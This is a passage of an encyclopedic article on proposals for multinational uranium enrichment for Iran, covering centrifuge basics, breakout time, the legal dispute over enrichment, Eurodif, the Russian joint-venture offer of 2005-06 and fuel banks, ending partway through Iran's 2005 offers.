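# Multinational uranium enrichment for Iran as an alternative to military strikes

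## Uranium enrichment in Iran and the threat to bomb it

Multinational enrichment is one proposal for resolving the long dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Iran would share ownership, and perhaps operation, of its uranium enrichment with other states, so that the programme could continue without other governments feeling a need to bomb it. Enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel and, if it continues long enough, into material for a nuclear weapon. Governments and scholars proposed such schemes from 2005 to 2026, but nobody built one. Israel and the United States struck Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and began a wider war on 28 February 2026.

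### How a centrifuge plant enriches uranium

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need 3–5% uranium-235, and weapon designers usually want about 90%, although a working bomb could use less, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023). Uranium below 20% is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at 20% or above is called highly enriched uranium (HEU).

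The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight. Technicians first convert uranium ore concentrate into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed. They feed the gas into a centrifuge, a cylinder spinning at very high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, operators pipe many together in a series of stages called a cascade. Each stage sends its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

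The measure of this effort is the separative work unit, or SWU. Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces it to an unpublished wartime paper by the physicist Paul Dirac. Suppose a plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 fractions x_F, x_P and x_W. Then

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

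The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either direction. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in. It measures sorting rather than electricity use. Bernstein points out that V corresponds to a theoretical minimum, which real machines far exceed.

If the feed is natural uranium and the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, producing a kilogram of 4% reactor fuel takes a little over 9 kg of feed and about 5.3 separative work units (SWU). Producing a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 224 kg of feed and 195 SWU. Roughly two-thirds of those 195 SWU go into raising the enrichment from 0.7% to 4%, because most of the feed is uranium-238 and removing the bulk of it takes the most work.

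The same centrifuges can therefore produce LEU for power reactors and HEU for weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* explains. To enrich further, an operator can feed enriched gas back into the machines or connect the cascades differently. Inspectors can measure what a cascade produces today, but the hardware does not stop its owner from enriching uranium to a different level next month.

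### Breakout and the covert path

Breakout time is the time a state needs, once it decides to do so, to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on the plant's enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment level of the uranium stockpile fed into it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Negotiators who want a longer breakout time therefore bargain over the number and type of centrifuges, how much uranium is stockpiled and how highly it is enriched.

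Breakout time measures only how long a state would need to produce the material for a bomb. The state would still have to turn the gas into metal and assemble an explosive package around it. *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, published in July 2025 by the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours negotiated limits, estimated that these steps would take Iran months for a crude device and a year or more for a missile warhead. It put Iran's breakout time just before the June 2025 strikes at a matter of days. Both estimates can be right because they cover different stages, and politicians have tended to quote whichever suits them.

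Breakout in this sense assumes that the state uses its declared plant, in front of inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks nuclear sites. A state could instead make the material at a secret site. The US government has judged Iran more likely to do this, with some reason, since Iran twice built enrichment plants in secret before others exposed them. The secret plant could be small. The Arms Control Association describes a worst case in which Iran had already installed some advanced centrifuges at a small hidden site and moved highly enriched uranium there, so that breakout might take only weeks. The IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and does not know how many centrifuges exist.

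According to the Congressional Research Service, American and IAEA officials used to express confidence that they would detect a breakout attempt at either monitored or clandestine sites. That confidence is hard to hold now. Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report from November 2026, when the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

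A jointly owned plant would put foreigners next to the declared centrifuges, but shared ownership would not directly address any kept elsewhere.

### From exposure to war

Iran began its secret enrichment programme in the late 1980s with equipment and material from Pakistan and China. According to Iran Watch, senior officials approved the Amad Plan, a project to build five nuclear weapons by 2004, in the late 1990s. The project made progress on weapon design and explosives testing but lacked the uranium or plutonium for a core. Iran halted the plan in late 2003 but continued some of the research on a smaller scale. Its leaders have always denied wanting a bomb.

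The open dispute began with an exposure:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group reveals a hidden enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak |
| October 2003 | Iran agrees with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment |
| September 2005 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement |
| 2006 | The board refers Iran to the UN Security Council; Iran announces enrichment to 3.6%; the Council orders it to stop |
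| September 2009 | The American, French and British leaders reveal a second hidden plant, Fordow, near Qom |
| July 2015 | Iran and six powers conclude the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) |
| May 2018 | President Donald Trump takes the United States out of the JCPOA |
| 2019–2021 | Iran drops the deal's limits in steps and begins enriching to 60% |
| June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran on the 13th; the United States bombs Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on the 21st |
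| September 2025 | UN sanctions return |
| 28 February 2026 | Israel and the United States open a war on Iran and kill its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei; a ceasefire begins in April and collapses in July |

The JCPOA was the only settlement that took effect. It aimed to keep Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb, at about a year. In mid-2013 Iran had more than 18,000 first-generation centrifuges and about 1,300 advanced ones. With these and its stock of enriched uranium, its breakout time was two or three months, by a later American estimate. The deal limited Iran to operating 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67%, keep more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, or enrich at Fordow. Iran also accepted closer inspection. In return, the other parties lifted or suspended most UN and European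 sanctions and some American ones.

Iran remained the sole owner of the plants, and most of the limits had an end date. When Trump withdrew, he complained of Iran's missiles, its funding of militant groups and its silence about its past weapons work. Iran had been complying with the deal, according to the Arms Control Association, and began to exceed the limits a year after the withdrawal. The association's figure for Iran's stockpile in June 2025 is 408 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, nearly enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA later put the amount at 440.9 kg.

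### Threats and attacks

Iran's enrichment program faced the threat of military force from the start. In August 2004 Israel's chief of staff, Moshe Ya'alon, said that Iran was seeking a nuclear capability and suggested that Israel should not rely on others to deal with it. Iran's foreign minister promised to retaliate against any state that tried a pre-emptive strike. American presidents of both parties repeatedly said that all options were on the table. Around 2010 the computer virus Stuxnet, which most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's enrichment equipment. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Israel might attack if Iran accumulated about 250 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, which he said would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Israel also assassinated several Iranian nuclear scientists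 during these years.

Every proposal for joint ownership of uranium enrichment went to governments that were discussing or preparing an attack, so those governments were never choosing between joint ownership and a peaceful status quo.

The attack of June 2025 came while American and Iranian negotiators were still exchanging proposals. According to the Arms Control Association, Natanz held 102 of Iran's 126 cascades, and Israel destroyed the small pilot plant there and cut the electricity to the large underground halls. Fordow had only 16 cascades but produced most of the uranium enriched to 60%, with 166 kg in the preceding quarter compared with 19 kg at the Natanz pilot plant. Fordow lies under a mountain, and Israel had no conventional weapon that could destroy it. The United States dropped twelve of its largest conventional bombs on the site. At Isfahan, it aimed at the entrances to the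 tunnels where Iran stored enriched uranium, because the tunnels themselves were too deep to destroy.

Opinions differ on what the strikes achieved. Trump declared the programme "obliterated". A first American intelligence report estimated a setback of months, and a later one estimated one to two years. Bombing could not remove Iranian engineers' knowledge of how to build centrifuges, and the enriched uranium was unaccounted for.

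Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran was preventive, meaning that it aimed to stop a rival from gaining a future capability rather than to forestall an imminent assault. American intelligence had assessed in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. When Netanyahu announced the strikes, he said Iran could produce one within months or a year, but he offered no evidence that it had decided to. The Arms Control Association opposed the strikes and so has reason to stress that they were preventive, but Netanyahu's words support that description. Israel feared Iran's capability to build a weapon, so a consortium that left the capability in Iran would have to address that fear.

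Enrichment was only one of several American reasons for the 2026 war, and the opening strikes seem to have done little damage to the plants. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* reports that on 4 March the IAEA saw no damage in satellite images to facilities containing nuclear material, except at the entrances to Natanz. By October, the service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) described the programme's status as unclear. As of mid-November Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025.

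### The quarrel over a right to enrich

The dispute over Iran's enrichment is legal as well as military. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 forbids most of its members, including Iran, from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA inspection. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes in conformity with the treaty's ban on spreading or acquiring weapons, though the treaty does not mention enrichment.

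Iran interprets the right as covering all stages of nuclear fuel production, at whatever enrichment level it chooses. In December 2026 its mission in Vienna insisted that no binding instrument caps enrichment at 3%, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). Three weeks earlier, foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei had said that Iran would never give up enrichment, which in his view the NPT guarantees, according to *إيران* (2026) from the Egyptian news site Vetogate. Russia's envoy to the IAEA also supported Iran that autumn, according to Press TV's *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable right’* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so it is a good source for Tehran's position but a poor one for other views. Since July 2025, Iranian law has made cooperation with the IAEA conditional on acknowledgement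 of the right to enrich.

American officials have long answered that a treaty silent on enrichment cannot confer a right to it, and that whatever right exists depends on good conduct. Iran hid its enrichment work for years, violating its 1974 safeguards agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023), the Security Council passed several resolutions between 2006 and 2010 requiring Iran to suspend enrichment, and Iran largely ignored them. In practice, the American position has changed considerably. The JCPOA accepted some enrichment in Iran without conceding that Iran was entitled to it. In February 2026 Trump said "we don't want any enrichment", ThePrint reported. This demand is known as zero enrichment.

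Israel never joined the NPT, and its governments argue that Iranian centrifuges are a danger whatever the treaty permits. They also argue that a state with Iran's record can run its power reactors on imported fuel, as many other countries do.

The text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty alone seems to support Iran's claim to a right to enrich uranium. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have all renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty, and all have enriched uranium without anyone treating it as a breach. But the right covers only peaceful use, and Iran's opponents doubt that its program is peaceful. A binding Security Council order to suspend enrichment also overrides the right while the order lasts. Governments disagree about whether such an order is in force today. The JCPOA's adoption set aside the earlier resolutions, and Britain, France and Germany used the deal's "snapback" clause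 to restore them in September 2025. Iran and Russia call the restoration void. A better legal argument would not settle the dispute, because Iran wants others to acknowledge enrichment on its own soil, and the United States and Israel want none there.

### Kinds of consortium

An enrichment consortium, an enterprise in which several states own and may jointly run a plant, is an attempt to give each side part of what it wants. The best-known working example is Urenco, which Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom founded in 1971. Nephew and Clawson (2025), in *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, sort the proposals for Iran into three groups. It helps to divide their last group in two, because a country can host a plant without working in it:

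- Iran as financier only: Iran pays for a stake in a plant abroad and takes enriched uranium in return, with no centrifuges on its territory.
- Iran as host without the technology: the plant stands in Iran, but foreigners control and operate it and Iranians take no part in the technical work.
- Fuel-cycle steps split among the members: Iran might convert imported ore into gas, for instance, and send it to a partner for enrichment.
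- Black-box operation: Iranians may use the centrifuges, while the design and maintenance of the machines stay closed to them.

Iran strongly resists the first arrangement, citing its experience as a shareholder in the European company Eurodif, which never delivered Iran's share of the uranium. The United States has previously refused any version that involves large-scale enrichment inside Iran. Nephew, a former American deputy envoy for Iran, and Clawson warn that any enrichment plant inside Iran creates a potential path to nuclear weapons, even with foreign staff. They concede that Washington may accept some centrifuges there to get a deal. In that case, they advise assessing the centrifuges on the assumption that Iran could one day seize them, whoever owns or operates them at first.

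## Part-ownership of a plant abroad and the Russian offer of 2005–06

If governments fear that Iran could seize any enrichment plant on its soil, the simplest solution is to build the plant in another country and give Iran a share of the ownership and the fuel. Iran entered such an arrangement under its last shah, and what happened to its money and fuel has affected its replies to similar offers ever since.

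### Eurodif, 1973–1991

Eurodif began as a French plan for a European enrichment company that would make its members less dependent on American and Russian suppliers. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands took part in the early talks but left to found Urenco, because they preferred centrifuges to the French method of gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas passes through porous barriers. Belgium, Italy and Spain stayed. Sweden dropped out, and Iran took over its 10% share.

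The partners argued hard over where to build the plant. Genton's 1980 report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, conceded that the Belgian and Italian sites were at least as good as the French one on economic and technical grounds, and that Italy had offered larger tax breaks. France won because its atomic energy commission led the project and owned the process. Three-quarters of the orders for the 15-billion-franc plant went to French companies, and the secrets of the barriers were easier to protect at home. Genton added that a French site removed the political risk of relying on a foreign country for a crucial link in the fuel supply of French reactors, but the other shareholders took on that risk.

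Iran held its share through a holding company, Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran's atomic energy organisation owned 40% of Sofidif, and therefore 10% of Eurodif. The French state company Cogema owned the rest of Sofidif, which together with its direct shares gave it 51.5% of Eurodif. Each member could take enriched uranium in proportion to its capital. Genton estimated that the plant could supply about a hundred 900-megawatt reactors at its full capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year. Iran's share would have fuelled about ten, and the Shah was planning about twenty.

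In 1974 the Shah lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion towards the plant's construction, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment, according to *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* in Arms Control Today, the Arms Control Association's magazine. Iran also took 20% of Coredif, a company formed to plan a second plant of the same kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. Iran gained little say in return. French law alone governed Eurodif, whereas Urenco rests on a treaty among its three founding states. Only France had access to the technology, which kept it from spreading but left the other partners badly placed to judge matters such as whether to invest in new equipment.

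Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who came to power in the 1979 revolution, at first had no interest in nuclear power. In June 1979 Iran told Eurodif's board that it would not honour its purchase commitments. It also stopped paying what it owed as a shareholder and made contradictory statements about whether it would keep its stake in Sofidif. Eurodif asked the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris to declare Iran in default, and estimated its losses for the years to 1990 at more than 9 billion francs. In October 1979 it won a court order freezing the $1 billion that the French commission owed Iran. Iran appealed, and the courts had to decide whether loan repayments owed to a foreign state are immune from seizure, the central issue in *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (1980). Italy had also signed up for more enrichment than its delayed reactor programme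 could use, but it negotiated its stake down from 25% to 16.25% and remained a member.

France and Iran argued for twelve years over repayment of Iran's loan. Pro-Iranian militiamen in Lebanon held eight French captives, and repayment was among their demands, according to Los Angeles Times' *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986), although both governments denied any connection. In 1986 France agreed to pay a first instalment of $330 million. By September 1989 it had repaid $630 million, according to MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989). At the end of 1991 it settled for a total of $1.6 billion, including interest.

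By then Iran wanted the uranium and demanded it under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused delivery. Iran was already under Western sanctions at the time. It remained a shareholder, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to Eurodif's technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif sat on Eurodif's supervisory board and passed dividends on to Iran. The Security Council imposed financial sanctions on Iran's atomic energy organisation in December 2006, and France then stopped authorising the dividend transfers. A spokeswoman for Areva, the French company that then controlled Eurodif, confirmed in Reuters' *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009) that Iran had never received any enriched uranium from France.

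### Does Eurodif prove Iran's point?

Iranian officials cite Eurodif as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign fuel. In *An Unnecessary Crisis*, Zarif (2005), then Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, complained that others had illegally withheld nuclear material Iran had bought and obstructed its rights as a shareholder in multinational companies. He argued that relying on foreign fuel would leave reactors worth billions of dollars hostage to the "political whims of suppliers".

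The dates do not support the simplest form of this complaint. Eurodif was due to make its first delivery to Iran in January 1981, a year and a half after Iran renounced the contract. In *Iran and a New International Framework for Nuclear Energy*, Carlson (2016), who formerly headed Australia's nuclear safeguards office, also places the first breach on Iran's side. In Carlson's account, Iran cancelled the agreement, refused its share and sued for its money, and only later asked for the fuel.

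The 1991 refusal is better evidence for Tehran, though the legal position is unclear. According to the French ministry, Iran gave up its right to the uranium in the same settlement that returned its money, but it may have had little choice if it wanted the $1.6 billion. Deseret News' *Release of French captives came with strings attached* reported that France agreed to "unrestricted" exports of Eurodif uranium to Iran when the last French captives in Lebanon went free in May 1988. If that report was right, France broke its promise. The refusal did little practical harm, because Iran had no working power reactor in 1991.

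Carlson notes that no power reactor has had to shut down because a supplier denied it fuel for political reasons. But after the revolution the United States stopped supplying fuel for the research reactor it had built in Tehran, and the reactor stood idle for years. Although the reactor was small, this is a clearer example of a political cut-off than Eurodif.

Eurodif shows that shares in a foreign plant give an owner little protection once relations break down. Iran owned a tenth of the company and had lent it a large sum, but could not obtain uranium or, after 2007, its dividends. The stake also weakened Iran's bargaining position, because French creditors could seize it.

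Enriching at home would not by itself make Iran independent, because it would protect against a cut-off at only one stage of the fuel cycle. Carlson puts Iran's known uranium reserves at about 4,000 tonnes, enough for roughly twenty reactor reloads. A large reactor programme would soon need imported ore, and Iran would also have to learn to make its own fuel assemblies, which is costly and slow.

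### The Russian offer, step by step

In August 2005 Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, and its talks with Britain, France and Germany broke down. Early in November Igor Ivanov, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, brought Tehran a compromise, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Joins Diplomatic Push on Iran*. Iran could keep converting uranium permanently if it gave up enrichment at home and took a share in an enrichment plant in Russia.

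**Conversion in Iran.** Accounts differed on how much of the conversion Iran could do. Bellona (2005), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that Iran would stop at uranium tetrafluoride, which Russia would turn into the hexafluoride gas that centrifuges need. American officials said Iran would make the gas itself. The difference matters because a store of hexafluoride could supply a hidden enrichment plant, whereas tetrafluoride is a solid and cannot feed a centrifuge. Either version was a concession, since the United States and the Europeans had previously opposed all conversion in Iran. The Europeans now wanted to limit Iran to converting domestic ore and require it to export the product. By an American estimate, that ore could still have yielded 250 to 300 weapons.

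The joint company would enrich Iran's uranium at a Russian centrifuge plant, but in December Russian diplomats were still unsure which plant it would use and how the material would travel. Iranian uranium also contains a good deal of molybdenum, which is lighter than uranium and so builds up during enrichment. Matthew Bunn of Harvard warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Russia's Nuclear Deal with Iran* (2006) that the molybdenum would "gunk up" the Russian machines.

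A Russian embassy official said on 20 December that Iranians might visit the plant but that Russia would not share the centrifuge technology, according to Arms Control Today's *New Iran Talks Set, but Prospects Gloomy*. Eight days later Javad Vaidi, who led Iran's negotiating team, indicated that Tehran saw the venture as a possible way to improve its own centrifuge programme, so the two governments plainly had different ideas of what the venture would offer Iran.

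Russia would return the enriched uranium to Iran as fuel for the Bushehr power reactor, which Russian engineers were building, and would later take away the spent fuel, which contains plutonium. The negotiators had not settled who would make the fuel assemblies. Analysts preferred that Russia do it, because if Iran received low-enriched uranium not yet made into fuel, it could enrich this further in a secret plant, with most of the separative work needed for weapons-grade uranium already done.

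The offer would have given Iran little fuel beyond what it was already due. Two agreements signed early in 2005 covered the supply of fresh fuel for Bushehr and its return after use, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. The offer added the shareholding, acceptance of the Isfahan plant and a chance to avoid referral to the Security Council. In return, Russia asked Iran to freeze enrichment on its own soil permanently.

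All five permanent members of the Security Council supported the offer in principle. The American national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, called it "a good avenue to explore" on 18 November. President George W. Bush endorsed it on 26 January 2006, at a press conference recorded in the Acronym Institute's *President Bush backs the Russian proposal to Iran* (2006). He said Iran should have civilian nuclear power if the fuel was made in Russia, travelled under IAEA inspection and went back to Russia afterwards. He wanted to deny Iran the technology to make a weapon.

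Some of this support was tactical. American and European officials told Arms Control Today that they expected Russia to vote for referring Iran to the Security Council if its own diplomacy failed, so an Iranian refusal would help secure Russia's vote. Russia did not want a nuclear-armed neighbour to the south, and it hoped to sell Iran more reactors after the Bushehr contract, which was worth over $800 million.

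### Iran's conditions

Iran never quite refused the Russian offer. When Moscow confirmed it in a diplomatic note on 24 December, Iran's foreign ministry denied having received any definite proposal, but said it would look favourably on any plan that recognised Iran's right to enrich on its own soil, the Taipei Times (2005) reported. Ali Larijani, Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, had said earlier that month that Iran might join foreign enrichment projects, but only to supplement its own. In Moscow on 25 January, he called the idea good but in need of improvement, and said future talks would cover the plant's location and the nature of the political and technical cooperation, according to RFE/RL's *Iran* (2006). Iran meanwhile proposed that foreigners invest in its own plant instead.

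Iranian critics asked why their country should pay for enrichment that employed none of its scientists. Iran also reportedly wanted Russia to give it security assurances against UN sanctions and a pre-emptive strike by Israel or the United States. The offer as reported contained no such assurances, so Iran would have given up the programme that others threatened to bomb without any promise from them or from Russia about what would happen next.

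The room for compromise narrowed after the IAEA's board voted on 4 February to report Iran to the Security Council and Iran responded by ending what remained of its suspension of enrichment. Two days later Sergei Kislyak, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that the joint venture was possible only if Iran restored the suspension, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Says Uranium Enrichment With Iran Possible* (2006). When Iranian negotiators came to Moscow on 20 February, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told President Vladimir Putin that Russia would do what it could to prevent a "forcible solution" (RFE/RL 2006). The remark shows that Russia, at least, saw the venture as a way to avert an attack.

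In late February Russian and Iranian officials met at Bushehr and announced a "basic agreement" on a joint company. The Sun Journal noted that Russia made the deal depend on an end to enrichment at Natanz, a condition Iran rejected. On 1 March Lavrov repeated the condition. Larijani answered that a moratorium was unnecessary because Iran's work was transparent. The Moscow talks ended that day with "no decisive breakthrough", according to a Russian delegate quoted in Dawn's *No progress at Russia, Iran talks* (2006).

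### Twenty centrifuges, 164 or 3,000

A last attempt at compromise concerned how much enrichment Iran could keep at home. Diplomats in Vienna described a Russian package in AFP's *Russia Offering Deal Which Includes Iranian Enrichment* (2006). Iran would briefly suspend all enrichment, ratify the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, and forgo industrial-scale enrichment for a long period while the Russian plant enriched uranium for it. The IAEA would then decide how many centrifuges Iran could safely run for research.

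The argument soon narrowed to a few numbers. A critique by David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Centrifuges & Limited Enrichment* (2006), makes it possible to compare them. They calculated that 500 of Iran's first-generation machines could make about 9 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, and that a bomb would need 15–20 kg. Scaling their figure up or down gives the following:

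| Centrifuges in Iran | Positions in March 2006 | Weapon-grade uranium per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Iran refused so low a limit | about 0.4 kg |
| 164 | Russia was willing; the United States refused | about 3 kg |
| 3,000 | Iran's demand | about 54 kg |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the machines worked well, and many of Iran's did not. On this basis, 3,000 centrifuges could have produced enough enriched uranium for about three bombs a year, while 164 would have needed at least five years to produce enough for one. The United States therefore objected to 164 mainly because of what Iran would learn, rather than how much the machines would produce. The test cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges, and officials considered learning to run a cascade of that size critical to running larger ones. One diplomat told AFP that twenty centrifuges would not let Iran master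 the technology and that 164 were "quite a difference". PBS (2006) reported that the White House said even a small cascade would help Iran acquire bomb-making technology. Washington had already rejected an Iranian proposal in 2005 to cap the programme at 164 machines.

Albright and Hinderstein were arguing against a plan by the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, for Iran to begin limited enrichment after a delay of several years. Their strongest point was that a team that had practised at a declared site would have fewer accidents and leak less gas when running a secret one, making it harder for inspectors to detect. This reasoning applies to any scheme that lets Iranians operate centrifuges, however few, and is the main argument for keeping the joint plant abroad.

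Standing beside the American secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, in Washington on 7 March, Lavrov denied that Russia had proposed small-scale enrichment in Iran (RFE/RL, 2006). In April Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade in its 164-machine cascade. Its ambassador to the IAEA was still speaking of a basic agreement with Russia on 22 April, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Still Talking To Russia About Uranium Enrichment* (2006), but he did not say whether the joint venture would replace enrichment in Iran. Nobody formally withdrew the offer, but it became irrelevant.

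American inflexibility was only one of the obstacles to a deal. It seems to have gained Washington little, since Iran soon had its 164 centrifuges anyway, with no long freeze on larger plants. But Iran had also rejected the suspension and was asking for 3,000 machines, with plans for over 50,000.

### The package of June 2006 and the Gulf proposal

In June 2006 the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany revived the idea of a Russian plant as part of a larger offer. They would help Iran build modern power reactors and make it a partner in an enrichment facility in Russia, which could process all the hexafluoride that Iran produced. To address the fear that fuel supplies could be cut off, they proposed a reserve of up to five years' supply for Iran, under IAEA supervision. The offer required Iran to suspend enrichment during negotiations.

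The six powers also softened the demand for a permanent end to enrichment. American officials suggested that Iran could resume after a moratorium if it answered the IAEA's questions and showed a "credible and coherent economic rationale" for enriching, according to the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025). The association thinks Iran would have needed years to meet these conditions. Even so, Iran might now use a foreign plant temporarily and later return to enriching at home. In August Iran said it was ready to talk but would not suspend enrichment first, and in December the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran.

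In the autumn of 2007 the Saudi foreign minister, Saud al-Faisal, said the Gulf Arab states had proposed a consortium for all users of enriched uranium in the Middle East, with a plant in a neutral country outside the region. He mentioned Switzerland as a possible host. The plant would supply each member according to its needs. Iran called the idea interesting but would not stop its own enrichment for it.

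The Gulf proposal had two advantages over the Russian one. It applied the same rule to the whole region, so Iran would not have been singled out, and it did not give control of Iran's fuel to a great power with its own disputes and deals. But a neutral host would have had to obtain centrifuges from one of the few companies that make them, probably on terms that kept their design secret. Even a neutral host would also have had to carry out binding United Nations sanctions if it was a member, as Switzerland had been since 2002. Such sanctions had just become an obstacle to Iran's shareholding in France.

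### Angarsk and the fuel banks

Russia meanwhile created a permanent institution based on the idea behind its offer. In January 2006 Putin announced a plan for international fuel-cycle centres open to any state on equal terms. A Russian and a Kazakh state company set up the first, the International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk in Siberia, as a joint venture in September 2007 (Loukianova, *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*). Customers may buy shares, but Russia alone controls the technology. Armenia and Ukraine later bought shares, but Iran did not.

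Angarsk offers one protection that Eurodif lacked. Russia keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium there, which the IAEA can call on for a state whose supply has failed for political reasons. The IAEA also has its own stockpile in Kazakhstan, under a 2015 agreement. The American investor Warren Buffett and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a foundation in Washington, contributed $50 million to it. Both reserves are a last resort, and fuel makers must still turn the uranium into assemblies that fit a particular reactor.

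The arrangement suits most countries but fits Iran badly. A state may draw on the IAEA's bank only if the agency's board is not considering any question about its compliance with inspections, and the board has been considering Iran's compliance for most of the time since 2003. The rule makes sense because the bank should not supply a suspected weapons programme. But Iran would lose the guarantee once it was accused, which is when it expects its supply to be cut off, and it regards the accusations as political. Nephew and Clawson note that the bank has not led Iran to turn off its centrifuges.

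A large reserve inside Iran would be a stronger guarantee, because foreigners could not easily take it back. It would also be more dangerous if it were held as enriched gas, which a hidden plant could enrich further. Finished fuel assemblies are a better compromise, since Iran would have to break them up and convert the uranium back into gas before enriching it. Several years' worth of assemblies for Bushehr would ease much of the fear of an embargo, but they would not cover reactors that Iran has yet to design.

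### What a foreign plant cannot settle

If the plant were in Russia or Switzerland, Iran could not seize its centrifuges for a breakout, and nobody would have reason to bomb them. A secret programme should also be somewhat harder, since Iran would have no declared plant where it could train operators and no lawful excuse for buying centrifuge parts. Inspectors who found a working centrifuge in Iran would know it was prohibited.

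This second benefit depends on Iran giving up the enrichment equipment it already has, and the Russian offer required only a freeze. Valerie Lincy and Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control objected at the time that Iran would keep a great deal of dangerous equipment. They preferred the example of Libya, which in 2003 let foreigners pack up its enrichment equipment and ship it out. Their objection has grown stronger as Iran has gained experience. By early 2006 Iran had run cascades of ten and twenty machines. By mid-2025 it had more than 120 full cascades and had made most of the centrifuges itself, so moving enrichment abroad would leave thousands of skilled people and an uncertain number of machines in Iran.

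A reliable fuel supply also would not meet all of Iran's reasons for enriching. The Arms Control Association lists standing and bargaining power alongside energy: Iran wants the same treatment as other non-nuclear members of the NPT, and it sees centrifuges as a way to press Washington if the United States abandons another deal. Carlson has little doubt that Iran developed enrichment for strategic purposes, at the least to have a weapons option within reach. If he is right, a better fuel guarantee could not have produced an agreement, because fuel was never Iran's main purpose. Iran's refusals alone do not prove this, since a government that cared only about its standing and its electricity supply would also have had grounds to refuse the terms of 2006.

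Iran would also have had to make a concession that is slower to reverse than the one it received. A host government can stop deliveries in a day, as France stopped Iran's dividends by decree, while a country that has dismantled its centrifuges needs years to rebuild them. When negotiators raised the idea of a consortium again in June 2025, Iran's foreign ministry called any version that replaced domestic enrichment unacceptable, according to Iran International's *Consortium cannot replace enrichment inside Iran, says Tehran* (2025).

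## Proposals for a jointly owned plant inside Iran

Under Iran's own offers, the centrifuges would instead stay in Iran, and foreigners could inspect them, invest in them or help run them. Several Western experts thought they could make such a plant safe enough for both sides to accept. They worked out who would own and run it, and what would happen if Iran broke the agreement.

### Iran's offers of 2005

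In November 2004 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. Its first offers included limits and inspections but no foreign share in the plant. On 23 March 2005 its negotiators proposed to restrict the programme's growth, turn all enriched uranium into fuel rods immediately, give inspectors continuous access to key sites and renounce reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from spent fuel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013*. Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a member of the Iranian team, recalls in *The Iran nuclear dilemma* (2015) that it also offered to enrich to no more than 5% and to export any enriched uranium it did not make into fuel.

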